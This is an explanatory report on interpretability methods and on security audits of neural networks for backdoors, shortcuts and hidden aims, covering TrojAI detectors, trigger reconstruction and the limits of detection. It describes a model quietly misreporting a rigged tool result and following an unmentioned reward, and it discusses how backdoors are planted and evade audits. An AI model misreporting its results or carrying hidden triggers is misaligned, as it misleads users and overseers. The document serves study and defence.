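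All these error rates concern claims about the text, because researchers can check those. Auditors usually want to know something else, such as whether the model suspects that it is being tested. Claims of that kind could be more or less reliable than the checkable ones. In one discouraging test with a known answer, a probe could detect from an activation whether a hint had caused the model's answer, but the explanations that Denamganaï examined never mentioned the hint. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood likewise finds that explanations may mention an influence without indicating whether it changed the outcome.

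### Repairs and trade-offs

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce confabulation by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones, as judged by Claude Opus 4.8. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague, since a vague claim is seldom wrong. Doing it only in the last 50 steps made claims more accurate with little loss on most other tests. The reward trains the verbaliser on claims that the judge can check, but claims about the model's own thinking neither gained nor lost reward.

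Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy version of the activation and uses the explanation to remove the noise. In the example with four directions, "horizontal" is now rewarded, because a noisy version of (1, 0) may look almost as much like (0, 1), and the explanation rules that out. In three models, 61–73% of claims were unsupported, compared with 78–84% for their standard autoencoders, and the explanations were about as useful. Dingeto proposes training the model under study so that content chosen in advance stays easy for a probe to read. The probe can then be used to check what the verbaliser writes, but only about that content.

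| Method | Needs known answers? | What it can express | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | No | Single tokens | One matrix multiplication | Nonsense in early layers |
| Jacobian lens | No | Single tokens | The same, after computing the average once | Misses effects that are rare or cancel out |
| Activation oracle | Mostly yes | Answers to chosen questions | Fine-tuning one model, then generating an answer | Guesses prompted by the question |
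| Natural language autoencoder | No, but needs written summaries for the warm start | Several paragraphs on any subject | Training two models, then about 500 tokens per activation | False details |

The amount of computation each method needs determines how it can be used. According to *Anthropic's J-Lens*, monitoring a model with the Jacobian lens while it generates text adds almost no computation if the monitor looks for a small set of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an autoencoder on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing's averaging reduces the number of explanations needed but can dilute a signal present at only one token.

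The weight a finding deserves also depends on what the method can express. If an oracle answers yes when asked whether a model represents the user as Russian, the question itself may have prompted the answer. An autoencoder's output that mentions Russian is better evidence, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue, because nothing in its prompt suggested the idea. They also raise the possibility that a model holds some information in a form that neither it nor a copy of it can put into words. Their example is a backdoor trigger, which a mechanistic method might detect even if no verbaliser could describe it.

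## When an internal description explains a single decision

To explain a single decision, an account has to identify internal states that are present on that input, describe their content correctly, and show that they affected the output. A correct description is not enough by itself, because the activation it describes may have had no effect on the output. The account also has to say why the model produced this output instead of a stated alternative.

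In Network 2, the door controller with y = h1 − h2, the door stayed shut for the visitor with a valid badge and a wrong PIN because h2, which stands for this mismatch, cancelled the badge's contribution. This explanation meets all four conditions. The unit h2 has activation 1, the description fits the visitor, and setting h2 to 0 opens the door. The same explanation would be bad for a visitor with neither credential, because h2 is 0 for that visitor and setting it to 1 would still leave the door shut.

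The internal states that explain a decision can depend on the alternative it is compared with. If a model answers a question with "The capital is Paris", some states may explain why it named Paris rather than Lyon, while others may explain why it answered in English rather than French.

### Necessary and sufficient states

Let M(x) be the lead of the actual output over the alternative on input x, for instance the difference between their scores. Let S be the units that the explanation names, S̄ all the others, and r a set of reference activations, such as averages. For a single input, the measures that Barez and colleagues define become

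necessity = 1 − M(x; S ← r) / M(x)

sufficiency = M(x; S̄ ← r) / M(x)

Suppose the lead is normally 4 and falls to 1 when a researcher replaces S. The necessity of S is then 0.75, but the model still gives the same answer. It would switch to the alternative only if the lead became negative, which corresponds to a necessity above 1. If replacing everything except S leaves a lead of 3, the sufficiency of S is 0.75.

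Barez and colleagues average these quantities over many inputs that show a behaviour, and an average can mislead about a single decision. Setting h2 to zero changes y for only one of the four possible visitors, so h2 accounts for 25% of cases by their measure of coverage, but it determines the decision for the visitor with the wrong PIN.

A state can also contribute to a decision without being necessary for it. If a door opens when y is at least 1, and two units each add 1 to y, removing either unit leaves the door open, but removing both shuts it. Yavuz found this kind of redundancy among the neurons of small language models, so an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that a state played no part.

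### Five dimensions as a checklist

Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating claims about a network's internals. Adapted to one decision, they are:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the named states account for? | Share of performance that remains when a reconstruction replaces the activations |
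| Stability | Does the account survive a new random seed or a reworded prompt? | Variation in a state's effect across paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the states necessary, sufficient and specific? | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity scores |
| Human interpretability | Do people predict or repair the model better with the explanation? | Success rate with the explanation minus success rate without it |

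Specificity is the size of a state's effect on the behaviour being explained, divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and on a set of control behaviours. If removing a state lowers the score by 3 on arithmetic and by 1 on each of three unrelated tasks, its specificity for arithmetic is 3/(3 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 0.5. A low value suggests that the model needs the state for many tasks, as it does grammar, so the state does little to explain this particular decision.

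The checklist only partly covers the four conditions. No dimension directly measures whether a label is true, and two people can agree on the label "wolf" for a state that responds to snow. The checklist covers the alternative only if the researcher builds it into M. Barez and colleagues say that other measures may be as good, that the thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis, and that testing all five dimensions may take too many resources in large studies.

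### What input attribution can answer

Input attribution scores the parts of the input. The simplest saliency map scores each pixel using the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. LIME fits a linear model using altered versions of the input, giving more weight to those closer to the original.

If LIME gave equal weight to all four visitors at the door, it would find

y ≈ −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b

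for Network 1 and Network 2 alike, since their outputs agree. The formula is right that badge and PIN matter equally. It contains no trace of h2, though, and it predicts 0.25 for a valid badge with a wrong PIN, where the true value is 0. No formula of this form can express "only if both" exactly.

A saliency map can do worse by missing the inputs responsible for a decision. For a visitor with neither credential, the sum inside Network 1's ReLU is −1. A small change to either input leaves y at 0, so both derivatives are 0 and the map is blank, even though the door is shut because the credentials are missing.

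Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish between identifying the attributes a system used and explaining how it used them. They put saliency maps in the first category and decision trees, which show the rule at each step, in the second. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) includes a photograph of a dog for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Such maps can't explain why the classifier chose one label over the other.

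Attribution methods can also be unfaithful and unstable. According to Barez and colleagues, different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Some are insensitive to the network's weights, while others change under transformations of the input that make no difference to the network. For example, the function y = 2x outputs 6 at x = 3, and multiplying the input by the derivative gives it a score of 6. Adding 10 to every input and subtracting 20 from the output leaves the output at 6 but raises the score to 13 × 2 = 26.

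These faults matter less when the question is about the input. If a map for the label "wolf" highlights the snow, that is reason enough to test the classifier on wolves without snow. Barez and colleagues recommend attribution for triage, debugging and initial audits. Sheh and Monteath think it may be all one can expect in a search for similar images or products, where nobody is trying to fool the system. According to Rabiza, saliency methods can also help find candidate parts that researchers can then test by intervention.

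### A tool that returned 492

The paper on natural language autoencoders by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describes three cases that go further than attribution to the input. The first comes from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

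The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later drew on that stored answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how active features affect one output, supported this account. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem. When it produced its answer, it attended to both its precalculated result and the tool's, but more strongly to its own.

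Results from two methods therefore indicate that an early answer was present and contributed to the output, which is good evidence about why the model wrote 491 instead of 492. But the graph estimates causal effects from gradients, and the case study doesn't report suppressing the "91" features to see whether the model then wrote 492. Graphs of this kind also usually hold the attention pattern fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended more to its own answer.

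The larger question for an auditor is why the model didn't mention the discrepancy, and the answer has to be inferred. The explanations referred to deception and an incorrect answer only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but was not planning to deceive. This is plausible, but it relies on the absence of earlier mentions, and these explanations can omit things that influence a model. The explanations in Denamganaï's examples, for instance, never mentioned a hint that a probe could detect.

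### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation where the model replied in Russian, the explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker. The word "vodka" in the prompt doesn't seem to have caused this, because the explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

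They then searched for language names in the explanations of five conversations, which had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. An autoencoder that named languages at random would not produce this pattern.

These references kept appearing, which suggested a fault in the training data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, training would reward the model for guessing a user's "real" language from slight clues. The researchers later found data of this kind. The find is impressive because the explanations had led to a specific and rather unusual prediction, which could easily have been wrong.

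The claim that these data caused the replies is still an inference, because the paper reports neither a model trained without them nor an intervention that removed the representation of Russian in this conversation. Sheh and Monteath would class this account as a model explanation, one that includes how training produced the system. In 2018 they complained that most research on explanation neglected this kind. Developers can use the account to identify what to fix, but it does less to explain why this particular prompt led to Russian rather than, say, Polish.

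### An edited rhyme

The third case includes an intervention. The prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and supplies the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 completes it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, the explanation already mentions a rabbit.

The researchers edited that explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They turned the original and edited texts back into activations and took the difference Δ. They then added it to the model's activation h at the line break:

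h + α‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength. At about 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the change succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that a direction derived from the description can change the rhyme, but it is less certain that the model was using this direction as a plan. They acknowledge that adding anything related to mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. They also tried a more exact test, replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text. This had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning. They may have chosen the wrong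 layer for Opus 4.6, or the plan may be spread over several tokens.

A related experiment avoids the problem of inserting the answer. A system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of a single token of the formula and added the resulting difference to that token's activation. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. Because the edit replaced only the word for the reward, it probably changed how the model represented the rule. However, the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

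On the checklist, the three main cases have different gaps:

| Dimension | Tool result | Russian replies | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Two methods agree, but the graph relies on estimated effects | No comparison with measured effects | Edit shifts the output in the predicted direction |
| Completeness | Silence about the conflict remains unexplained | Choice of language only partly explained | Half the attempts fail |
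| Stability | One detailed example | Five conversations, five languages | One couplet, two models |
| Causal validity | No reported removal of the "91" features | One word replaced, no retraining | Added direction works, full replacement fails on Opus 4.6 |
| Human interpretability | Suggested a hypothesis to auditors | Led researchers to faulty data | Readers could predict the direction of the change |

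None of the cases includes a comparison group of people who worked without the explanations, which Barez and colleagues' measures of usefulness require. The Russian case comes closest to demonstrating practical value, though it has the least direct evidence about causes inside the network. That may be enough for a developer who wants to repair a model, but someone who has to decide whether the model deceived a user needs the interventions missing from the first case.

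### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, as in medicine or criminal justice, developers should use models that are interpretable by design, so that nobody has to rely on such reconstructions. She mainly criticizes explanations that are themselves a second, simpler model. If the simpler model matched the original on every input, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong on some inputs. If it is wrong in one case in ten, a person affected by a decision can't know whether theirs is one of those cases.

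She also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate. On structured data with meaningful entries, such as a patient's age or a defendant's record, she finds that simpler models often do about as well. One example is a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences. It predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts, and anyone could check its predictions by hand.

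One reply is that an intervention, such as setting h2 to zero and seeing the door open, tests the network itself and not an imitation of it. But many current methods do rely on a second model to explain the first. The features in the attribution graph and the sentences from the autoencoder both come from separately trained networks with errors of their own, so Rudin's worry applies to them.

Another reply is that interpretable models may not be available for the task. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts concepts chosen by people, then bases its decision only on those. For a skin image, the concepts might be asymmetry, border and colour, and a doctor could correct a wrong one and see the diagnosis change. Barez and colleagues note that these models are less accurate when the chosen concepts omit something relevant. Newer versions recover accuracy by letting extra information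 through the bottleneck, but people can't interpret that information, so the decision is only partly explained. Other designs force a network to use few connections and let it learn its own features. These networks also lose accuracy as they become sparser, though making them larger can compensate. No model of either kind yet matches the leading language models.

Recent evidence on structured data supports Rudin's view. In Liu and Yang's experiments, GPT-6 Astra wrote simple formulas that recovered the planted relationships in small clinical networks at close to their full strength. If such a formula predicts deaths as well as the network does, a hospital might as well use the formula. However, the researchers simulated their patients, and real records may contain relationships that are harder to express in simple formulas.

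Interpretability by design also doesn't guarantee a fair decision. Liu and Yang's records understated deaths among older women farmers, and a transparent model trained on those records could learn the same error. The error would be easier to see, but someone would still have to look for it and know that the records were wrong. Rudin's advice is strongest for decisions about people based on tabular data. It offers little help to someone auditing a general-purpose language model already in use.

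### Explanations for the person affected

Suppose a bank's network rejects a loan application. A description of the network's features and activations could be accurate and still useless to the applicant. She may need to know that the bank recorded her income wrongly, or how much income would have been enough, and both answers can come from querying the network without examining its internals. Internal evidence becomes more useful if she suspects that the network treated her address as a sign of her ethnicity, though an expert would probably have to interpret it for her. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation that interpretability researchers understand may be opaque to experts in other fields, and vice versa.

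User studies give little reason to assume that a correct explanation leads to better judgement. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, perhaps because they had more information to take in. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. Participants in both studies were using the predictions rather than being affected by them, so the results are only indirect evidence about people who want to contest a decision.

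Sheh and Monteath suggest that when a service robot surprises someone, an explanation the person will accept may be better than a true one. That may be harmless when a robot took the long way round a building, but it would be a bad rule for loan decisions because, as they also observe, a user may be unable to tell a true explanation from a rationalisation. For compliance and investigations after a failure, they want explanations drawn from the actual decision process.

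European law requires something more modest. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who considers those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must belong to one of the high-risk categories in Annex III of the Act, other than critical infrastructure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives employment, education and access to essential services as examples.

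It is unclear how many people can currently use this right. The Act, including Article 86, became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. But an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. On a plain reading, the right already applies, but the high-risk category it depends on does not yet. Systems in use before 2 December 2027 also remain largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

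Article 86 does not mention activations or internal mechanisms. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make the decision, which may have only black-box access to a model that another company built. A bank could perhaps satisfy the article by stating which facts counted against an applicant and what part a human employee played. Someone would still have to test that statement against the model to know whether it is faithful.

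## Security audits for planted triggers and accidental shortcuts

A security audit of a model is a search for faults that someone could exploit. To plan one, an auditor has to settle what access they have, which fault they are looking for and what counts as finding it. For example, a company that buys a finished model may have the weights but no record of the training data, and it might look for an accidental shortcut, a backdoor or a hidden aim.

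Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, distinguishes detecting a backdoor, producing an input that triggers it, reconstructing the rule that determines which inputs trigger it, and removing the behaviour without knowing the rule. A tool that can do one of these may fail at the others. In Network 3, the door controller with the extra term ReLU(t), an auditor could detect the backdoor by finding that something besides badge and PIN affects the door. They could also trigger it by setting t = 1 for a visitor with no credentials, reconstruct the rule by working out that any t of 1 or more opens the door, or remove the behaviour by deleting the term.

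A shortcut is a feature of the input that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task, like the snow behind the wolves. Nobody plants it, but an attacker who discovers it may be able to use it like a trigger. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call such weaknesses "natural trojans" and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass.

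Inside the network, a shortcut may look just like a backdoor, since in both cases an irrelevant feature controls the output. Shortcuts arise by accident and affect ordinary inputs, so ordinary data contain evidence of them. Attackers plant backdoors deliberately and normally choose triggers that ordinary data do not contain, so random testing can miss them.

### Explaining malware detectors

Early work on shortcuts in security systems explained one prediction at a time. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, argued that LIME suited such systems badly, because it fits a single linear model and treats features as independent. The bytes of a program depend heavily on their neighbours. Their method, LEMNA, also needs only black-box access, but it fits a mixture of several linear models and limits how much the weights of adjacent features can differ:

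|β₂ − β₁| + |β₃ − β₂| + … + |β_M − β_(M−1)| ≤ S

Here β_j is the weight of feature j and M is the number of features. A small S makes the method treat neighbouring bytes as a group.

Guo and colleagues applied LEMNA to five networks, all at least 98.6% accurate. Four found where functions begin in compiled programs, a step in reverse engineering. The fifth detected malicious PDF files from 135 features. When the researchers blanked out the five bytes that LEMNA ranked highest, the four function-finding networks kept their original answer in at most about a quarter of cases. Many explanations matched rules experts already use, such as looking for the padding that compilers insert between functions.

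The explanations of mistakes were more useful for an audit. One network missed the start of a function because the bytes just before it usually occur in the middle of a function. The researchers made new training examples by replacing the misleading features with random values, then retrained the networks. On 3,000 test PDFs, missed malicious files fell from 28 to 10 and false alarms from 13 to 5. But the new examples seem to have come from errors on those same test files, so the improvement on new files may be smaller.

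*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six explanation methods on four systems. Two detected Android malware, one from an app's listed properties and the other from its code. The third detected malicious PDFs, and the fourth detected vulnerabilities in source code. Three of the methods were white-box: simple gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers. The other three were LIME, the related method SHAP, and LEMNA.

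| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | Does removing the top features change the prediction? | Integrated gradients and LRP did best on average |
| Sparsity | Does the explanation single out a few features? | White-box methods did best |
| Completeness | Does every input get a usable explanation? | Only with white-box methods |
| Stability | Do repeated runs give the same top features? | Always for white-box methods; about 31% overlap for the others |
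| Efficiency | Is the method fast enough for an analyst? | 0.01–0.07 seconds for white-box methods, 0.2–175 for the others |
| Robustness | Can an attacker manipulate the explanation? | Known attacks on every method except LEMNA, which had not yet faced such a test |

The two studies disagree about how LEMNA compares with LIME. Guo and colleagues found that LIME did no better than choosing features at random on their PDF detector. Warnecke and colleagues found that LIME had better descriptive accuracy than LEMNA on all four systems, including the PDF detector. They had written their own version of LEMNA with different settings, so the ranking may depend on the implementation and settings.

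The most useful finding for auditors was that all four systems relied partly on features unrelated to security. The PDF detector counted boxes the size of US letter paper. The first Android system treated a touchscreen, a launcher entry and permission to use the internet as signs of a harmless app, although malicious apps often have them too. The vulnerability detector gave weight to semicolons, brackets and equals signs. The systems had also learned sensible features. The first Android system associated permission to send text messages with malware, and the second picked out code that intercepts messages and calls.

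These explanations work because the inputs already have names, and a security analyst knows that paper size does not make a file dangerous. When the inputs are pixels, the analyst has to work out what a highlighted region means. Later tools such as SemanticLens look for shortcuts among a network's internal units instead, but queries can be enough when a shortcut affects many inputs.

### The TrojAI programme

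Backdoors are harder to study because researchers seldom know whether a real model has one. TrojAI, which began in 2020 with funding from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, addressed this by building models with known backdoors. Reese and colleagues wrote the programme's final report. The test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them compromised. The models ranged from networks of a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

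The programme ran in rounds, each on one task, such as classifying images, answering questions or detecting malware. Research teams developed detectors using some models labelled as sound or compromised. They then submitted the detectors to NIST, the US standards institute, which ran them on models the teams had never seen. For each model, the detector gave a probability that the model contained a backdoor. Later rounds supplied fewer labelled models, sometimes only one sound and one compromised, which was more realistic because a buyer rarely has hundreds of similar models to compare.

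The main measure became the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen compromised model a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. An auditor can't work out from a high AUC where to set the threshold for raising an alarm.

The organisers also had trouble defining a backdoor. If a network consistently mislabels one kind of input, the cause may be a trigger or just poor training. They therefore tried to make all the models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes in a network that nobody has tampered with. False alarms remained a major problem.

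### Traces in the weights

Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of tampering without running the model. A typical detector computes the average, spread and largest values of each layer's weights, along with measures of the layer's structure. It then learns from models labelled as compromised or sound which combinations of these numbers distinguish the two.

One method needs only the final layer of a classifier. If a trigger sends any image to the same class, that class has to accept an unusually wide range of internal states, and its row of weights tends to have an unusually large sum. Suppose the sums for five classes are 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 5.0. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the full range:

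Q = (5.0 − 2.2) / (5.0 − 1.9) = 0.90

For five values, a Q above about 0.71 usually indicates an outlier. The fifth class is therefore suspicious, although the calculation does not identify the trigger.

Weight analysis was often very accurate. Reese and colleagues list seven rounds for one team's detector. Its AUC was at least 0.95 in five of them, which covered malware detectors, question-answering models and agents in simulated environments, but only 0.75 on object detectors and 0.72 in a later malware round. A simpler linear method did little better than guessing on the object detectors, with an AUC of 0.51–0.56.

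These results depend partly on how the test models were made. The order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, so weights in the same position may have different functions in two networks trained from scratch. Sorting the weights before comparing them raised the linear method's AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 on one set of traffic-sign classifiers. But when the models all started from the same pretrained network, their units were already in matching order, and sorting could lower the score.

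Backdoor detection also became less accurate as models grew, in a comparison that kept the data and trigger type fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network has more spare capacity, so a backdoor needs only small changes to many weights. They caution that differences in architecture and the number of available examples may also contribute.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The other main approach is to search for the trigger itself. In its simplest form, the detector takes ordinary inputs x and a suspected target class c, then looks for one small change δ that sends them all to that class. It minimises

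average loss(f(x + δ), c) + λ × size(δ)

where f is the network, the loss is low when the network chooses c, and λ sets the penalty for large changes. The search uses the network's derivatives, so it needs the weights. In Network 3, for a visitor with no credentials and t = 0.1, y rises by 1 for every unit increase in t, so the search would raise t until the door opened.

Reese and colleagues consider trigger search arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models became larger. In the object detection round where weight analysis did poorly, a trigger search method called ODSCAN came first with an AUC of 0.93. Trigger search also gives auditors a proposed trigger that they can test on new inputs.

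The search can find a trigger that nobody planted, because two classes may be so similar that a small change turns one into the other. A method called Ex-Ray tries to recognise such cases by intervening on the network's neurons, much like activation patching. It finds a small set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between inputs of the two classes, also swap the labels. It then finds the neurons that account for the proposed trigger's effect. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger probably exploits an ordinary difference between the classes. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41% and of two others by up to 25%.

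Text is harder to search for triggers because a word can't change by a small amount. A method called PICCOLO replaces an unknown word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary, and the search can adjust these probabilities gradually. It then checks whether the network is unusually sensitive to the most likely words, since the search rarely recovers the exact trigger. On 3,839 language-processing models and two more recent types of attack, its AUC was around 0.9.

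BAIT, the most successful method for large language models, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. Training a model to give a fixed sentence makes each word of that sentence a strong cue for the next, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a response to harmless prompts and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the tokens that follow. Its average AUC was 0.98 on 125 models, and it scored 1.00 in both versions of a TrojAI round.

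Perfect scores in the language model rounds warrant some caution. A different method that looked for memorised text also scored 1.00 in the April 2024 round, but that round had only 12 test models. If six of them had no backdoor and the detector raised no false alarms, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. The models in BAIT's tests also gave fixed sentences when triggered, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors that change a model's behaviour in more varied ways.

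### Where detection fell short

Detectors often failed on models unlike those their developers had worked with. One team's detector did well in the fourth image round but poorly on models from the second and third, even though the basic task was the same. Another team's detectors transferred better with each round, so some of the weakness came from design. Adapting a detector from images to text took considerable work, even when the general idea stayed the same.

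Despite the high scores, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger could be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation instead of a particular word.

Removing a backdoor was also difficult. TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (A_before − A_after) / A_before × C_after / C_before

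A is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works, and C is the model's performance on ordinary tasks. The score multiplies the fraction of A that a repair removes by the fraction of C that it keeps, so a repair that halved A and kept 90% of C would score 0.45. For models without a backdoor, the first factor counts as 1, so leaving them unchanged gets the full score. The best average on the leaderboard for a late 2024 round on language models was 0.52, and the organisers' example program scored 0.45.

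### Understanding or statistical traces

Most of these detectors used very little semantic understanding. Weight statistics can show that a model resembles known compromised ones, but not what any part of it does. Trigger reconstruction examines how the output responds to changes in the input and uses the weights mainly to guide the search. Ex-Ray comes closer to describing functional roles because it identifies neurons that control the choice between two classes, though it doesn't have to name what those neurons represent.

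One detector identified compromised agents in simulations where agents had to avoid lava. It relied on a difference that people can interpret: in a sound agent, some parts of the scene counted against moving into the lava, while a compromised agent lacked these negative contributions. The detector fed such contributions into a trained classifier, so it didn't need the concept of lava. It had an AUC of 0.99 in one environment and, without retuning, 0.98 in a randomised version. This is encouraging for methods based on what a network does, though the two environments were closely related.

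Language models can make weight analysis look more like understanding. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about the weights of tiny transformers, such as whether a transformer had dead neurons or had learned a shortcut for a specific input. A learned layer turned each row of weights into a vector that the model could read like a token.

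They first tried to teach the model to simulate these transformers. Its accuracy stuck at 45% when it had to carry out a whole MLP block in one step, because it had learned a shortcut of its own. A transformer layer adds its result to the existing activations, so the model could get 45% right from those activations alone and ignore the weights. Accuracy reached 99% once the model only had to multiply activations by weights and ordinary code did the rest.

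For the audit, Kabra and colleagues trained the oracle on about 4,400 transformers without backdoors, some sound and some with harmless abnormalities such as dead neurons or oversized weights. They then tested it on 50 sound and 50 compromised transformers. On one standard type of backdoor, the AUC was 0.93, and the oracle could detect 94% of compromised models while flagging 20% of sound ones. On a mixture of four types, the AUC fell to 0.81.

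In the mixed test, a handmade statistic scored slightly higher than the oracle on the standard backdoor type (0.93 against 0.89). But across the four types, the statistic ranged from 0.45 to 0.93, while the oracle stayed between 0.74 and 0.89. The oracle is therefore more reliable when the auditor doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect.

The oracle answers in English, but Kabra and colleagues say that it detects statistical correlates of backdoors, not the mechanism. A linear probe on its early layers could separate clean from compromised models with an AUC of 0.88. Starting from the model that had learned to simulate transformers lowered the score on the mixed test from 0.81 to 0.73, although it helped on the standard type. Kabra and colleagues did not test whether a small detector without language would do as well. The transformers had only about 2,000 weights each, and feeding all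 the weights of a large model to an oracle would be impractical.

### What no efficient audit can guarantee

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors escape every efficient test. For some kinds of model, the proof covers auditors who have all the weights, so it also rules out detection by any method that interprets those weights in a reasonable time. A clean audit therefore can't guarantee that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor.

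The theorem shows that some backdoors can be undetectable, not that most are, and TrojAI's detectors found many others. The guarantee of undetectability covers any model under black-box testing, but only particular training methods under white-box testing, so white-box access can still help with many models. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defences that don't depend on detection, such as having the supplier prove that it trained the model correctly, though each has limits.

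Other results show that the limit depends on what the network can compute and how the attacker planted the backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attacks that must work for a randomly chosen trigger. When computation is limited, defending against them is easier than learning the function from examples, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough that their workings can be obscured.

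Kaneko considers backdoors planted only through the labels of training examples. If a network can learn the trigger rule from these examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, every such backdoor either failed for the attacker or could be reconstructed. But the argument concerns recovering the rule, and it assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor checking a model before release usually lacks.

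### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the models it flags, because compromised models are likely to be much rarer in practice than in TrojAI's tests. Suppose a detector catches 90% of compromised models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If an auditor applies it to 1,000 models, of which 10 are compromised, it would be expected to flag 9 compromised models and about 50 sound ones.

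| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

Only about 15% of the flagged models are compromised. In general, if p is the share of models that are compromised, s the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

sp / (sp + a(1 − p))

If half the models were compromised, as in TrojAI, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If only 10 in 1,000 were compromised, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half its alarms to be correct. With the Weight Oracles' setting of 94% detection and 20% false alarms, fewer than 5% of alarms would be correct at that rate of compromise.

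The detector is still useful because it reduces 1,000 models to about 59 that need a closer look, and a model it doesn't flag has about a 0.1% chance of being compromised, down from 1% before the test. One of the TrojAI teams suggests using fast weight analysis first and trigger reconstruction on whatever it flags. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about eight compromised models and two or three sound ones would remain, so roughly 77% of the final alarms would be correct. The errors may not be independent, though, because a strong accidental shortcut could both leave unusual weights and provide a working trigger, and both tests would then flag a model that nobody had tampered with.

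## Security audits for hidden aims in language models

A language model has a hidden aim if it pursues something its developers did not intend without revealing it. The best detectors in TrojAI searched for one trigger or one planted response. A hidden aim may involve neither, because it can lead to different outputs in different situations.

Suppose that for each prompt x a model picks the answer y with the highest value of

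Ŝ(x, y)

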